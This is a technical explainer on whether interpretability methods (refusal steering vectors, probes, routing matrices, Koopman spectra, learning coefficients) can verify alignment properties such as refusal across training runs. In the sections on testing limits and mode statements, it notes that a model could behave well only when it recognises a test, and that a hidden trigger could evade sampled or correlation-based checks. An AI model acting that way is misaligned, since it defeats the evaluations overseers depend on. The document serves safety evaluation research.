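# Can interpretability tools verify alignment properties across training runs?

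## What verifying an alignment property across training runs would require

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside neural networks. Developers design how a language model learns, but they don't write the computation it ends up carrying out. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

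The phrase "arbitrary inputs" matters for AI safety. An alignment property is something people want to be true of a model's behaviour or aims, for example that it does not deceive its users. Developers mostly test for such properties by sending the model many prompts and scoring the answers. If researchers could determine whether a property holds by measuring something inside the model, they could in principle cover prompts nobody has tried. They would want to repeat the check whenever the model changed, and models change often. A developer saves copies during training, fine-tunes the result on more specialised data, distils it (trains another model to imitate it) and later trains a new model from scratch.

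Refusal is a convenient example because it is easy to recognise and well studied. Chat models usually decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This is a more modest property than honesty, which is much harder to define.

### Looking inside a model that refuses

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token, called the hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives, and the model turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers who study refusal tend to look at the hidden states just before the reply begins, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

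A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden state. To build one for refusal, a researcher collects hidden states from prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, then fits a weighted sum of the numbers in each state that separates the two groups. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. Naseem (2026) stresses this limitation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of these methods.

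An intervention goes further by changing a hidden state and observing the effect on the output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer and each of several token positions, they computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They then picked the most effective of these vectors using a separate set of instructions. When they added it to the hidden states during harmless requests, the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. A vector that changes behaviour in this way is called a steering vector. The experiment worked across 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

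A direction can set off a refusal. Explaining what normally produces that direction when a harmful request arrives would require describing a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out one behaviour. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) cites work that traced the refusal direction back to features earlier in the network that activate it. Finding circuits in large models is laborious and often fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, used it to graph how features influence one another on a given prompt, and tested those graphs by intervening in the original model. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses about the original model.

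The "features" here come from sparse dictionary methods, the best known of which is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A single hidden state seems to mix many concepts. An SAE is a small additional network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature represents something a person can name. This rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. A missing refusal feature may therefore reflect the SAE's training data more than the model.

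### From a loose claim to one that someone can check

"This direction makes the model refuse" is a fine summary of an experiment like the one on yoga, but nobody could verify it as it stands. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an interpretability claim should name the exact quantity it targets and the interventions that give it meaning. A verifiable claim needs to specify the internal quantity, the behaviour, the set of inputs, the tolerance and the strength of support.

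A description of the internal quantity has to include the layer, the token position and, for steering, the strength, because another group cannot reproduce "the refusal direction" without these details. For example, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at layer 20 with strength 100, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 16 with strength 2.5. There may also be more than one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer, and most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

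The behaviour has to be something that a person or a program can score, and it has to be the behaviour people care about. Joad and colleagues steered their models on 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal and half of which were harmless. With nearly every direction, refusals rose towards 100 per cent on both halves, so accuracy stayed close to the 50 per cent that the unsteered models scored. The vectors do cause refusal, but a model that refuses everything has not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Describing the behaviour as "refuses harmful requests" rather than "refuses" would therefore claim a safety property that the experiment doesn't support.

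The set of inputs covers formatting as well as topic. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) found that measured refusal rates changed sharply with the prompt's format and the limit on reply length. Tolerance is how often the behaviour may fail, or how far a measured quantity may deviate, before the claim counts as false.

Strength of support can take three values. Support is sampled when someone ran a number of cases and counted. It is estimated when a calculation approximates the answer from assumptions about the network, without a guarantee. It is proved when an argument covers every input in the stated set, as a certified bound does. With all five parts in place, the loose sentence becomes something like this:

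> Subtracting Gemma 7B's mean hidden state on 128 harmless instructions from its mean hidden state on 128 harmful ones, at one named layer and token position, gives a vector. When this vector is added at that layer, at every token position, the model's replies to at least 95 per cent of harmless instructions drawn from the Alpaca dataset contain a phrase from a fixed list of refusal phrases. This applies when the model always picks the most likely next token and writes at most 512 tokens. The evidence for this claim comes from a random sample of 100 of these Alpaca instructions.

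The 95 per cent tolerance is only illustrative; the rest follows the set-up of Arditi and colleagues. The rewritten claim is longer, but a second laboratory could disprove it if it were false.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to separate three levels of causal claim. A correlation between hidden states and refusals supports the claim that refusal can be read from a layer. An intervention can show that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it doesn't establish that someone has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim, for example that a different hidden state would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where the model complied, needs even stronger evidence and doesn't extend to other prompts without a model of the underlying causes.

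Published work often blurs these levels. Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown, though they blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its causal claims to follow. Ten papers are limited evidence about a whole field, but someone who wants to verify a result on a second model needs to know those assumptions to check whether they hold there.

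### Three meanings of "across training runs"

A training run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point, data order and random seed. People who ask whether a result holds "across training runs" may mean quite different comparisons.

The least demanding comparison is between checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in the same run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides language models with 154 checkpoints per run, from the untrained network to the final step, 143,000. A property that holds at step 100,000 may fail at step 101,000, but the network is still recognisably the same, and a researcher can follow a direction from one checkpoint to the next.

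A fresh run repeats training from the start with a different seed. PolyPythias has ten such runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size use the same data, code and training settings, and differ only in their initial weights and in how documents are grouped into batches. Accuracy was broadly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two runs with similar average accuracy can therefore answer a particular question differently, and for safety that difference may matter more than the average.

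Another case is the successor model, made from an earlier model by fine-tuning, further training or distillation. Developers face this case most often, and the changes are deliberate, since fine-tuning is meant to alter behaviour. Joad and colleagues note that fine-tuning can substantially reorganise a model's internal representations, and they do not assume that their findings on refusal carry over to models with very different alignment training.

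How to define the internal quantity depends on which models are being compared. Between neighbouring checkpoints, it can make sense to reuse the same vector. In a fresh run it generally doesn't, because nothing in training ties the 50th coordinate of one network's hidden state to the 50th coordinate of another's. A distilled model may have shorter hidden states, so the old vector may not fit. In these cases, the quantity has to be defined by a procedure that anyone can run on the new model, such as "average over these prompts, subtract, and choose the layer by this rule". Running it produces a new vector and a new claim, which needs its own support unless there is reason to think the old support transfers.

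### What behavioural tests leave open

To check whether each new model refuses harmful requests, one could test it on many prompts instead of examining its internals. This is often sensible, and one can use elementary statistics to work out how much the tests can establish.

Suppose a model fails on each prompt independently with unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a side effect, and it applies unchanged to language models. With no failures in 10,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.03 per cent, or one failure in roughly 3,300 prompts.

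Typical safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the rate of harmful output when 520 prompts produce none, and 0.14 per cent when 2,100 prompts, the largest test suite it covers, produce none. A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts has a 73 per cent chance of completing a 313-prompt test without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to the refusal claim above. Even if all 100 steered replies were refusals, the sample would support only a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

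Whether a failure rate of 0.03 per cent is small depends on how many queries the model receives. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. Over ten million queries, a model with a failure rate at the 0.03 per cent bound would fail about 3,000 times. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need to run about three million prompts without a failure.

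The formula also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so ten thousand rewordings of the same few requests provide less information than ten thousand separate requests. Testing only one reply per prompt can also mislead, since *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures on repeated runs of identical prompts under identical settings. The most serious limitation for safety is that the bound doesn't apply to prompts from other distributions. An attacker searches for prompts that cause failures, and a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass any number of tests it could recognise.

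Every new model needs its own sample, because the bound applies only to the weights that produced the replies. Running ten thousand prompts on each of the roughly 7,700 checkpoints in a collection like PolyPythias would produce about 77 million replies. Comparing a model with its successor is harder still when failures are rare in both. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines a model that occasionally writes code with a security flaw, before and after fine-tuning on secure examples. Two thousand replies per model typically contain no failures, which is too few to tell whether the fine-tuning helped. Only a far larger sample confirmed that it had.

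Interpretability might fill this gap, but access to a model's internals is not enough by itself. A probe scored on 10,000 prompts, or a steering vector tried on 100, is also tested only on a sample, so the results are subject to the same bound and don't cover other inputs. To do better, researchers need a reason why the internal measurement holds beyond the prompts tried, and a separate reason why it holds in the next model.

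## How a hidden state contributes to a behaviour through separate modes

The refusal direction that made Gemma 7B decline a question about yoga is a single vector in a hidden state. Hidden states usually carry many things at once, and a behaviour may depend on several of them to different degrees. We can describe this by splitting the information passing through a hidden state into hidden-state modes, which are independent directions that each have a measurable strength. These are different from data modes, which are patterns in the training data. A useful description must not depend on the coordinates used to record the model, or nobody could repeat the measurement on a retrained model. The simplest case is a network with no nonlinear steps.

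### Why a single coordinate means nothing by itself

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix A to get a hidden state h, and multiplies h by a matrix B to get its output y:

h = Ax, y = Bh, and therefore y = BAx.

For any invertible matrix G, replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ changes the hidden state from h to Gh, so every number in it may change. The output is BG⁻¹GAx, which still equals BAx, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two networks. Training doesn't favour either network merely for having tidier hidden numbers. "Coordinate 50 is large" is therefore a fact about one of infinitely many ways to write the same computation. In real networks, nonlinear steps that act on each coordinate separately rule out most of these changes, but reordering the neurons is always possible.

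A singular value decomposition (SVD) partly solves this. It breaks a matrix into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern, with a singular value that measures the strength of the link. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. But applying an SVD directly to A isn't enough, because if G doubles every hidden number, the singular values of A double too.

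The remedy is to rescale the data first so that every direction in the input and in the hidden state has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. Statisticians call this step whitening, and the whole method canonical correlation analysis. After whitening, the singular values are correlations between 0 and 1. The top mode is the pair of combinations, one of input numbers and one of hidden numbers, that correlate most strongly. The next mode is the most strongly correlated pair that doesn't correlate with the top one, and so on. Doing the same between the hidden state and the output gives another set of modes.

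### A two-mode example

The following numbers are invented. Each request has two independent features, harmfulness (x₁) and formality (x₂), and each reply gets two scores, one for refusal (y₁) and one for brevity (y₂). The hidden state has two coordinates, and every quantity has mean 0 and variance 1:

- h₁ = 0.8x₁ + noise
- h₂ = 0.6x₂ + noise
- y₁ = 0.72h₁ + 0.54h₂ + noise
- y₂ = 0.30h₁ − 0.40h₂ + noise

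The noise terms are independent and stand for everything else that affects the hidden state and the reply. Without them, every strength in the example would equal 1, because the input would exactly determine each hidden combination and the hidden state would exactly determine each output.

Harmfulness correlates with h₁ at 0.8 and formality correlates with h₂ at 0.6, and these correlations are the input strengths. The output strengths are the correlations between each behaviour and the hidden combination that best predicts it. For refusal, that combination is 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, with a correlation of 0.9. For brevity, it is 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, with a correlation of 0.5.

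The combinations that carry the input differ from the combinations that predict the output, so the two sets of strengths don't say how input features reach the scores. For that, one needs the correlation between each input-side combination and each output-side combination:

| | Predicts refusal (output strength 0.9) | Predicts brevity (output strength 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Carries harmfulness (input strength 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
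| Carries formality (input strength 0.6) | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The four numbers in the body of the table form the routing matrix. Multiplying the numbers along a route gives its total effect. Harmfulness reaches the refusal score with strength 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576, and formality reaches it with strength 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324. In this invented model, refusal depends mainly on the request's harmfulness, but its formality has more than half as much influence.

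We can now change the basis to h₁′ = h₁ + h₂ and h₂′ = 2h₂. The refusal score becomes 0.72h₁′ − 0.09h₂′ + noise. The weight on the second coordinate has changed from 0.54 to −0.09, so anyone reading the weights one by one would conclude that this coordinate hardly matters and, if anything, discourages refusal.

The modes give the same result as before. The combination that carries harmfulness is now h₁′ − 0.5h₂′, which equals the old h₁. The combination that predicts refusal is now 0.8h₁′ − 0.1h₂′, which equals the old 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. Their correlation is still 0.8 because each combination takes the same value on every request as it did before. The same argument works for any invertible change of basis.

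### The routing matrix beyond linear maps

*A Spectral Theory of Computation* (Renshaw-Whitman, 2026) introduces the routing matrix and extends it to nonlinear networks. The paper is a self-published draft from MATS, an AI safety research training programme, and has not been peer reviewed. Renshaw-Whitman wrote it with assistance from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Several claims in its summary are stronger than its proofs support, so the exact definitions and conditions matter.

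An SVD of the whitened relation between input and hidden state gives input strengths σⱼ and hidden directions wⱼ. An SVD of the whitened relation between hidden state and output gives output strengths τₖ and hidden directions w̃ₖ. The entry Rⱼₖ of the routing matrix is the inner product of wⱼ and w̃ₖ, and the strength of the route from input mode j to output mode k is σⱼRⱼₖτₖ. These routes sum to the full input-output relation only if everything in the input that affects the output passes through the hidden state.

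Renshaw-Whitman uses kernels to handle nonlinear networks. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two points are. Using one amounts to adding many nonlinear features of the data, such as squares and products, without writing them out, and then running the linear method on those features. The kernel determines which kinds of nonlinear structure the analysis can detect, so a routing matrix only has meaning relative to its kernel.

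The kernel also limits the claim of invariance. According to the summary, the routing matrix stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the hidden state, but the proof covers only changes that preserve the kernel's similarity scores. For common kernels based on distance, those are rotations and shifts, so stretching one coordinate tenfold may change the routing matrix. The stronger invariance in the two-mode example depends on a linear kernel and exact whitening. In practice, researchers add a small constant before inverting the covariance matrix to keep the calculation stable, so even the linear result is approximate.

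Renshaw-Whitman also says that the strengths and the routing matrix together fully describe a computation, apart from the choice of hidden coordinates, but the theorem behind this claim also requires the input and output patterns. Swapping the labels "harmfulness" and "formality" in the example would leave all the strengths and routing weights unchanged, but the model would then refuse mainly on the basis of formality. Two models with the same strengths and routing weights might therefore be responding to different things.

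Most hidden states have far more than two modes, so a usable description has to leave some out. By the paper's exact formula, the resulting squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded routes. In the example, the squares of the four routes add up to 0.552, of which the route from harmfulness to refusal contributes 0.332, or 60 per cent. The summary describes keeping the strongest modes on each side as optimal, but the paper later acknowledges that this can be a poor choice. If harmfulness affected only brevity, and formality affected only refusal, keeping the strongest input mode (harmfulness) and the strongest output mode (refusal) would preserve a pair with no connection, so a sensible selection has to be based on whole routes.

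The summary also claims that strengths can only fall with depth. The proof applies to singular values before whitening, and only if a layer meets a condition that rules out certain kinds of stretching. Those unwhitened values depend on the units of the hidden state (with a linear kernel, doubling every hidden number doubles them), so they aren't the strengths in the routing matrix. Renshaw-Whitman notes that the whitened strengths typically stay constant from layer to layer, and attributes all changes between layers to the routing matrix. That attribution is too strong in the exact linear case, where an extra reversible linear layer only changes the basis and so alters neither the strengths nor the routing matrix.

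The number of samples needed depends on how far apart the strengths are. To estimate the top k modes reliably, a researcher needs many more than k²/gap² samples, where the gap is the difference between neighbouring strengths. The example has two modes with input strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, so k²/gap² is 4/0.04 = 100. If the strengths were 0.80 and 0.78, it would be 10,000. When two strengths are nearly equal, small sampling errors can mix the two modes together in the estimate. A researcher could still measure how much information the two carry together, but couldn't tell which one carries harmfulness.

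The framework's most useful feature for alignment is that the output can be any score of the model's behaviour. A researcher could replace the next-token predictions with a toxicity score or a probe for truthfulness, and would need to repeat only the output side of the calculation. If the refusal score is the only output, the routing matrix in the example shrinks to its left-hand column, 0.8 and 0.6. In principle, a researcher could build one such column for every behaviour of interest and see which behaviours rely on the same modes.

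So far, Renshaw-Whitman has proposed the method and tried it on linear maps, small neural networks and simple symbol-processing machines. One test compared two networks, with 32 and 8 hidden units, trained on the same three-input regression task and measured on 400 samples. They performed about equally well, but the wider network spread its information over more modes, and its routing matrix was closer to diagonal, meaning that each input mode fed mostly one output mode. Networks can behave alike but route information differently, so a changed routing matrix after retraining wouldn't by itself show that a safety property had been lost.

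Nobody has shown that the method works on a language model. Because each layer of a transformer adds to the vector it receives, a measurement of what one layer adds misses the information already in that vector. A single token's hidden state is also incomplete, because later layers draw on the hidden states of other tokens too. Using the hidden states of all tokens together would include the missing information, but the object to analyse would be much larger.

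### Koopman modes

A routing matrix describes one hidden state, but language models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps in between. Koopman methods offer a way to follow modes through these layers. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) defines the Koopman operator U for a system that moves from state x to state T(x). U maps any function f of the state to a new function that gives f's value one step later, so (Uf)(x) = f(T(x)). U is linear in f even when T is not linear in x, because the future value of f + g is the future value of f plus the future value of g.

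For example, suppose that at each step x₁ becomes 0.9x₁, and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ + x₁². The square makes the system nonlinear, but adding s = x₁² as a third quantity makes it linear, because s becomes 0.81s and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ + s. The matrix for this linear system has eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5. Each eigenvalue belongs to a Koopman mode, a pattern that is multiplied by that number at every step. After ten steps, the mode with eigenvalue 0.9 has 35 per cent of its original size, and the mode with eigenvalue 0.5 has 0.1 per cent. Few real systems can be made exactly linear with such a short list of functions, so researchers usually pick a list and fit the best linear approximation.

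In August 2026, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, applied this idea to language models. They treat the layers as time steps and follow the hidden state of one token. Whatever attention brings in from other tokens counts as an outside input, u. They choose a list of functions Ψ and fit matrices A and B so that

Ψ(next layer) ≈ AΨ(current layer) + Bu.

Using an invertible matrix T to rewrite the list in another basis turns A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The set of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, is therefore the same in every basis, though it still depends on which functions are on the list.

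Their main theorem is about identifiability, or whether the evidence determines a single answer. If the list is closed under the layer's dynamics and several statistical conditions hold, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. Four times as much data therefore halves the error. Real lists are only approximately closed, which adds an error that more data can't remove.

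Dhor and Chen tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, using text from Wikipedia. Nobody knows these models' true eigenvalues, so Dhor and Chen split the samples into two halves from separate text sequences, fitted a matrix to each half and measured the distance between the two spectra. This distance fell with more data on all three models. Quadrupling the data halved it on Qwen3-8B-Base, as predicted, but cut it by only about a third on GPT-2 small. The test measures repeatability, so it wouldn't detect an error common to both halves, such as one caused by a badly chosen list.

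The theorem also gives a minimum number of samples. For GPT-2 small, the guarantee for eigenvalues needs about 10 million samples. The experiment used roughly 400,000, so the evidence that eigenvalues are repeatable comes from the experiment rather than the theorem. The guarantee for the modes themselves needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples, more than anyone could collect, because some eigenvalues are so close together that tiny errors mix up their modes.

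Dhor and Chen also propose training sparse autoencoders with an added penalty for errors in predicting the features at one layer from those at the layer before. Ordinary training rewards only an accurate and sparse description of a single layer. At the same level of sparsity, the penalty reduced the split-half distance by 41 per cent. This makes the spectrum more reproducible, which any check across models would need, but it doesn't make the features easier to interpret or more relevant to behaviour.

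Koopman modes have the strongest mathematical guarantee, but they mattered less in a test of behaviour than principal components, which come from a much older method. Principal components are the directions in which hidden states vary most. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Deleting eight Koopman modes removed 25 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while deleting the top eight principal components removed 60 per cent. Dhor and Chen prove that the two sets of directions can't coincide unless the Koopman modes are at right angles to each other, which they weren't in any of the models.

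Dhor and Chen also compared training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. They had proposed calling two models distinct when their spectra differ by more than the split-half distance, and two of the runs were distinct by this rule. They regard this as a failure of the rule, which allows for sampling error but not for mismatches between the lists of functions used for the two models. A usable test would need an estimate of how much spectra normally vary between seeds.

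The spectrum also depends on whether the analysis treats attention's contribution as an outside input. It isn't entirely one, because attention computes it partly from the hidden state that it then changes. When Dhor and Chen first removed the part of that contribution that the hidden state could predict, the eigenvalues moved by five to nine times the split-half distance. Two careful teams could therefore publish different spectra for the same model, which is an example of the wider problem that several explanations may fit one network.

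A read-out matrix C connects Koopman modes to a behaviour by turning Ψ into a score. If a researcher adds a vector δ to Ψ at some layer, the predicted change in the score m layers later is the sum over modes of λₖᵐCΠₖδ, where λₖ is the eigenvalue of mode k and Πₖδ is the part of δ that lies in that mode. The formula would be very useful for steering because it would show in advance which parts of a refusal vector persist to the end of the network, but Dhor and Chen haven't checked it against real interventions. It also assumes that every layer has the same matrix A, and in their measurements a shared matrix predicted the step from one layer to the next 16 to 39 per cent worse than separate matrices did.

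Some evidence suggests that Koopman eigenvalues can track changes during training, though it comes from much simpler systems. Redman trained 25 agents per setting on three control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and fitted Koopman models to the agents' movements. In one pole-balancing setting, the largest eigenvalue shifted while the agents' reward was nearly flat, before the reward rose later in training. Such a shift would be a helpful warning sign when comparing checkpoints, but these eigenvalues describe motion in a simulator, not the hidden states of a network.

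### What a mode statement leaves unproved

With enough data, a researcher could turn the two-mode example into a claim of this kind:

Across 5,000 requests from one dataset, the combination of hidden-state values that best tracks harmfulness has an estimated correlation of 0.80 ± 0.05 with the combination that best predicts the refusal score.

The claim is precise enough for another laboratory to check. The evidence for it is an estimate rather than a proof, and even if the claim is correct, it can miss much of what matters for safety.

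Linear modes can miss a nonlinear dependence. Suppose a model refuses whenever h₁ is far from zero in either direction. If positive and negative values of h₁ are equally common, the correlation between h₁ and refusal is zero, even though h₁ alone determines whether the model refuses. A kernel that includes squares would reveal the link. Renshaw-Whitman suggests running the analysis with both a linear and a nonlinear kernel, since higher strengths under the nonlinear one point to structure that a linear probe can't detect. If the strengths don't rise, such structure may still exist, because a kernel tuned to the wrong scale can miss it too.

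The strengths are also averages over the sampled inputs, so rare behaviour barely affects them. If a model refuses half of all requests and a hidden trigger reverses its decision on one request in 100,000, the correlation between its decisions with and without the trigger is 0.99998. No realistic sample would distinguish that from 1, but an attacker who knew the trigger could use it on every request. As with behavioural tests, the result also doesn't extend to requests from other distributions.

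Routing weights also come from correlations. Renshaw-Whitman argues that they separate features a network uses from features it only encodes. This holds in the linear example, where the equations are known and all the information passes through h. In a language model, where some information bypasses the measured state, a direction can predict refusal just because it correlates with the real cause. Checking the claim there would still require an intervention.

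The measured effects also depend on how the behaviour is scored. Suppose the refusal score in the example came from an automated grader that tended to mistake short replies for refusals, so that it measured an equal mix of refusal and brevity. Formality raises refusal but lowers brevity, and the two effects nearly cancel in this mix, so the measured effect of formality would drop from 0.324 to 0.06. The measured effect of harmfulness would stay at 0.58. A developer using this grader would conclude that refusal depends almost entirely on harmfulness, even though the model's refusals still depended on formality as much as before.

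A truthfulness probe can mislead in a different way. If the probe is a weighted sum of the same hidden numbers the analysis examines, the probe's own direction best predicts its output, and the output strength is exactly 1, even if the probe has learned to detect confident wording instead of truth.

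## How parts of a model respond to patterns in the training data

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a model through its weights rather than through its hidden states, as the routing matrix and the Koopman spectrum do. Researchers who use it look at how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The loss is the quantity that training lowers. For a language model, it measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. Some changes to the weights don't affect the loss at all, such as replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ in the linear network. That freedom made single coordinates meaningless, but in singular learning theory researchers measure how much of it there is. If a part of the network can't change without making the predictions worse, the model presumably uses that part to make them.

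### The local learning coefficient

Let K be the rise in loss when the weights move away from their trained values. Choose a small tolerance ε and consider all nearby weight settings with K < ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the exact law has an extra logarithmic factor.)

With a single weight u and K = u², the region is the interval where |u| < √ε. Its length is 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With two weights and K = u² + v², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example K = (u + v)². Here the loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change it. The region is a strip along the line u + v = 0,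 with a fixed length and a width proportional to √ε. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 even though there are two weights.

In simple cases like these, a direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays flat. If the data determine all d weights of a model, λ is d/2. Unlike individual hidden numbers, λ doesn't change when the weights are rewritten in other smooth coordinates.

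However, λ measures how constrained the weights are, not how much they matter. Suppose a weight θ has the trained value 1 and K = ½s²(θ − 1)². Then λ is 1/2 for every positive s, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which can be arbitrarily small or large.

Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained weights w* and repeatedly takes a small downhill step with some random noise added, while a spring-like term of strength γ pulls it back towards w*. In the ideal case, it visits each setting w with probability proportional to

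exp(−τL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss and τ, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss. The estimate of λ is τ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*. For K = u² with no spring, the average of u² is 1/(2τ), and multiplying by τ gives 1/2, as it should.

### Data modes

The loss depends on the training data as well as the network, so it helps to split up the data too. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) starts from a table with one column for every possible context and one row for every possible next token, where each entry is the probability of that token in that context. A singular value decomposition of the table gives the data modes, each of which pairs a pattern among contexts with a pattern among continuations. Data modes don't depend on any trained network,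 unlike hidden-state modes, which are specific to one.

In an invented example, every context ends in a full stop, and the next token is either a capitalised word or a new line. Half the contexts lead to a capitalised word 90 per cent of the time, and the other half lead to a new line 90 per cent of the time. If we weight the contexts by how often they occur, the decomposition has two modes. One, with strength 0.71, describes the average continuation, and the other, with strength 0.57, describes the contrast between the two kinds of context. Chen and Murfet computed modes from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found patterns involving punctuation, infinitives and new lines.

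If only one context in 10,000 favours a new line, the strength of the contrast mode falls to about 0.009. Chen and Murfet prove, under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients depend on small modes, that estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below some threshold. SGLD follows gradients, so a mode that barely affects them has little effect on where the sampler goes. In practice, the estimate describes a simplified data distribution without the small modes. The inverse temperature affects how much detail remains.

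Chen and Murfet use this result to explain why estimates can be reliable even when training hasn't reached an exact minimum of the loss. The result also suggests that a safety check based on these estimates could miss a rare hidden trigger, because the trigger would probably contribute only a tiny mode. Correlations between hidden states and behaviour can miss such a trigger too. A researcher could measure on data where the trigger is common, but would have to know what the trigger was.

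### Susceptibility

The learning coefficient says how constrained a component is, but not which patterns in the data are responsible. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, address this by working out what would happen if the data changed slightly. They mix a little of a new distribution q′ (such as computer code) into the original distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.

They then choose a component C, for example one attention head (a part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens). For each sampled setting of the weights, φ measures how much the loss rises when only C's weights change and all the others stay at their trained values. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the new data come in:

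χ = (1/τ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

The angle brackets mean an average over the samples. Since τ⟨φ⟩ is closely related to the component's own learning coefficient, χ measures roughly how fast that coefficient responds to the data.

This looks as if it would require sampling again with the new data, but it doesn't. Let ΔL be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Mixing in a small share h of new data multiplies the probability of each weight setting by about exp(−τhΔL), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h therefore gives −τ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩), and dividing by τ leaves

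χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

A model's response to a small change in the data is measured by a derivative, which equals minus a covariance. So one set of samples around the existing model is enough to estimate its response to any number of such changes.

The new distribution can consist of a single token y in a single context x. The result, χ_xy, has one value for each component C. Once the component's average is subtracted, a negative value means that the weight changes in C that harm the model's overall predictions also tend to make y less likely after x, which suggests that C helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that C works against predicting y.

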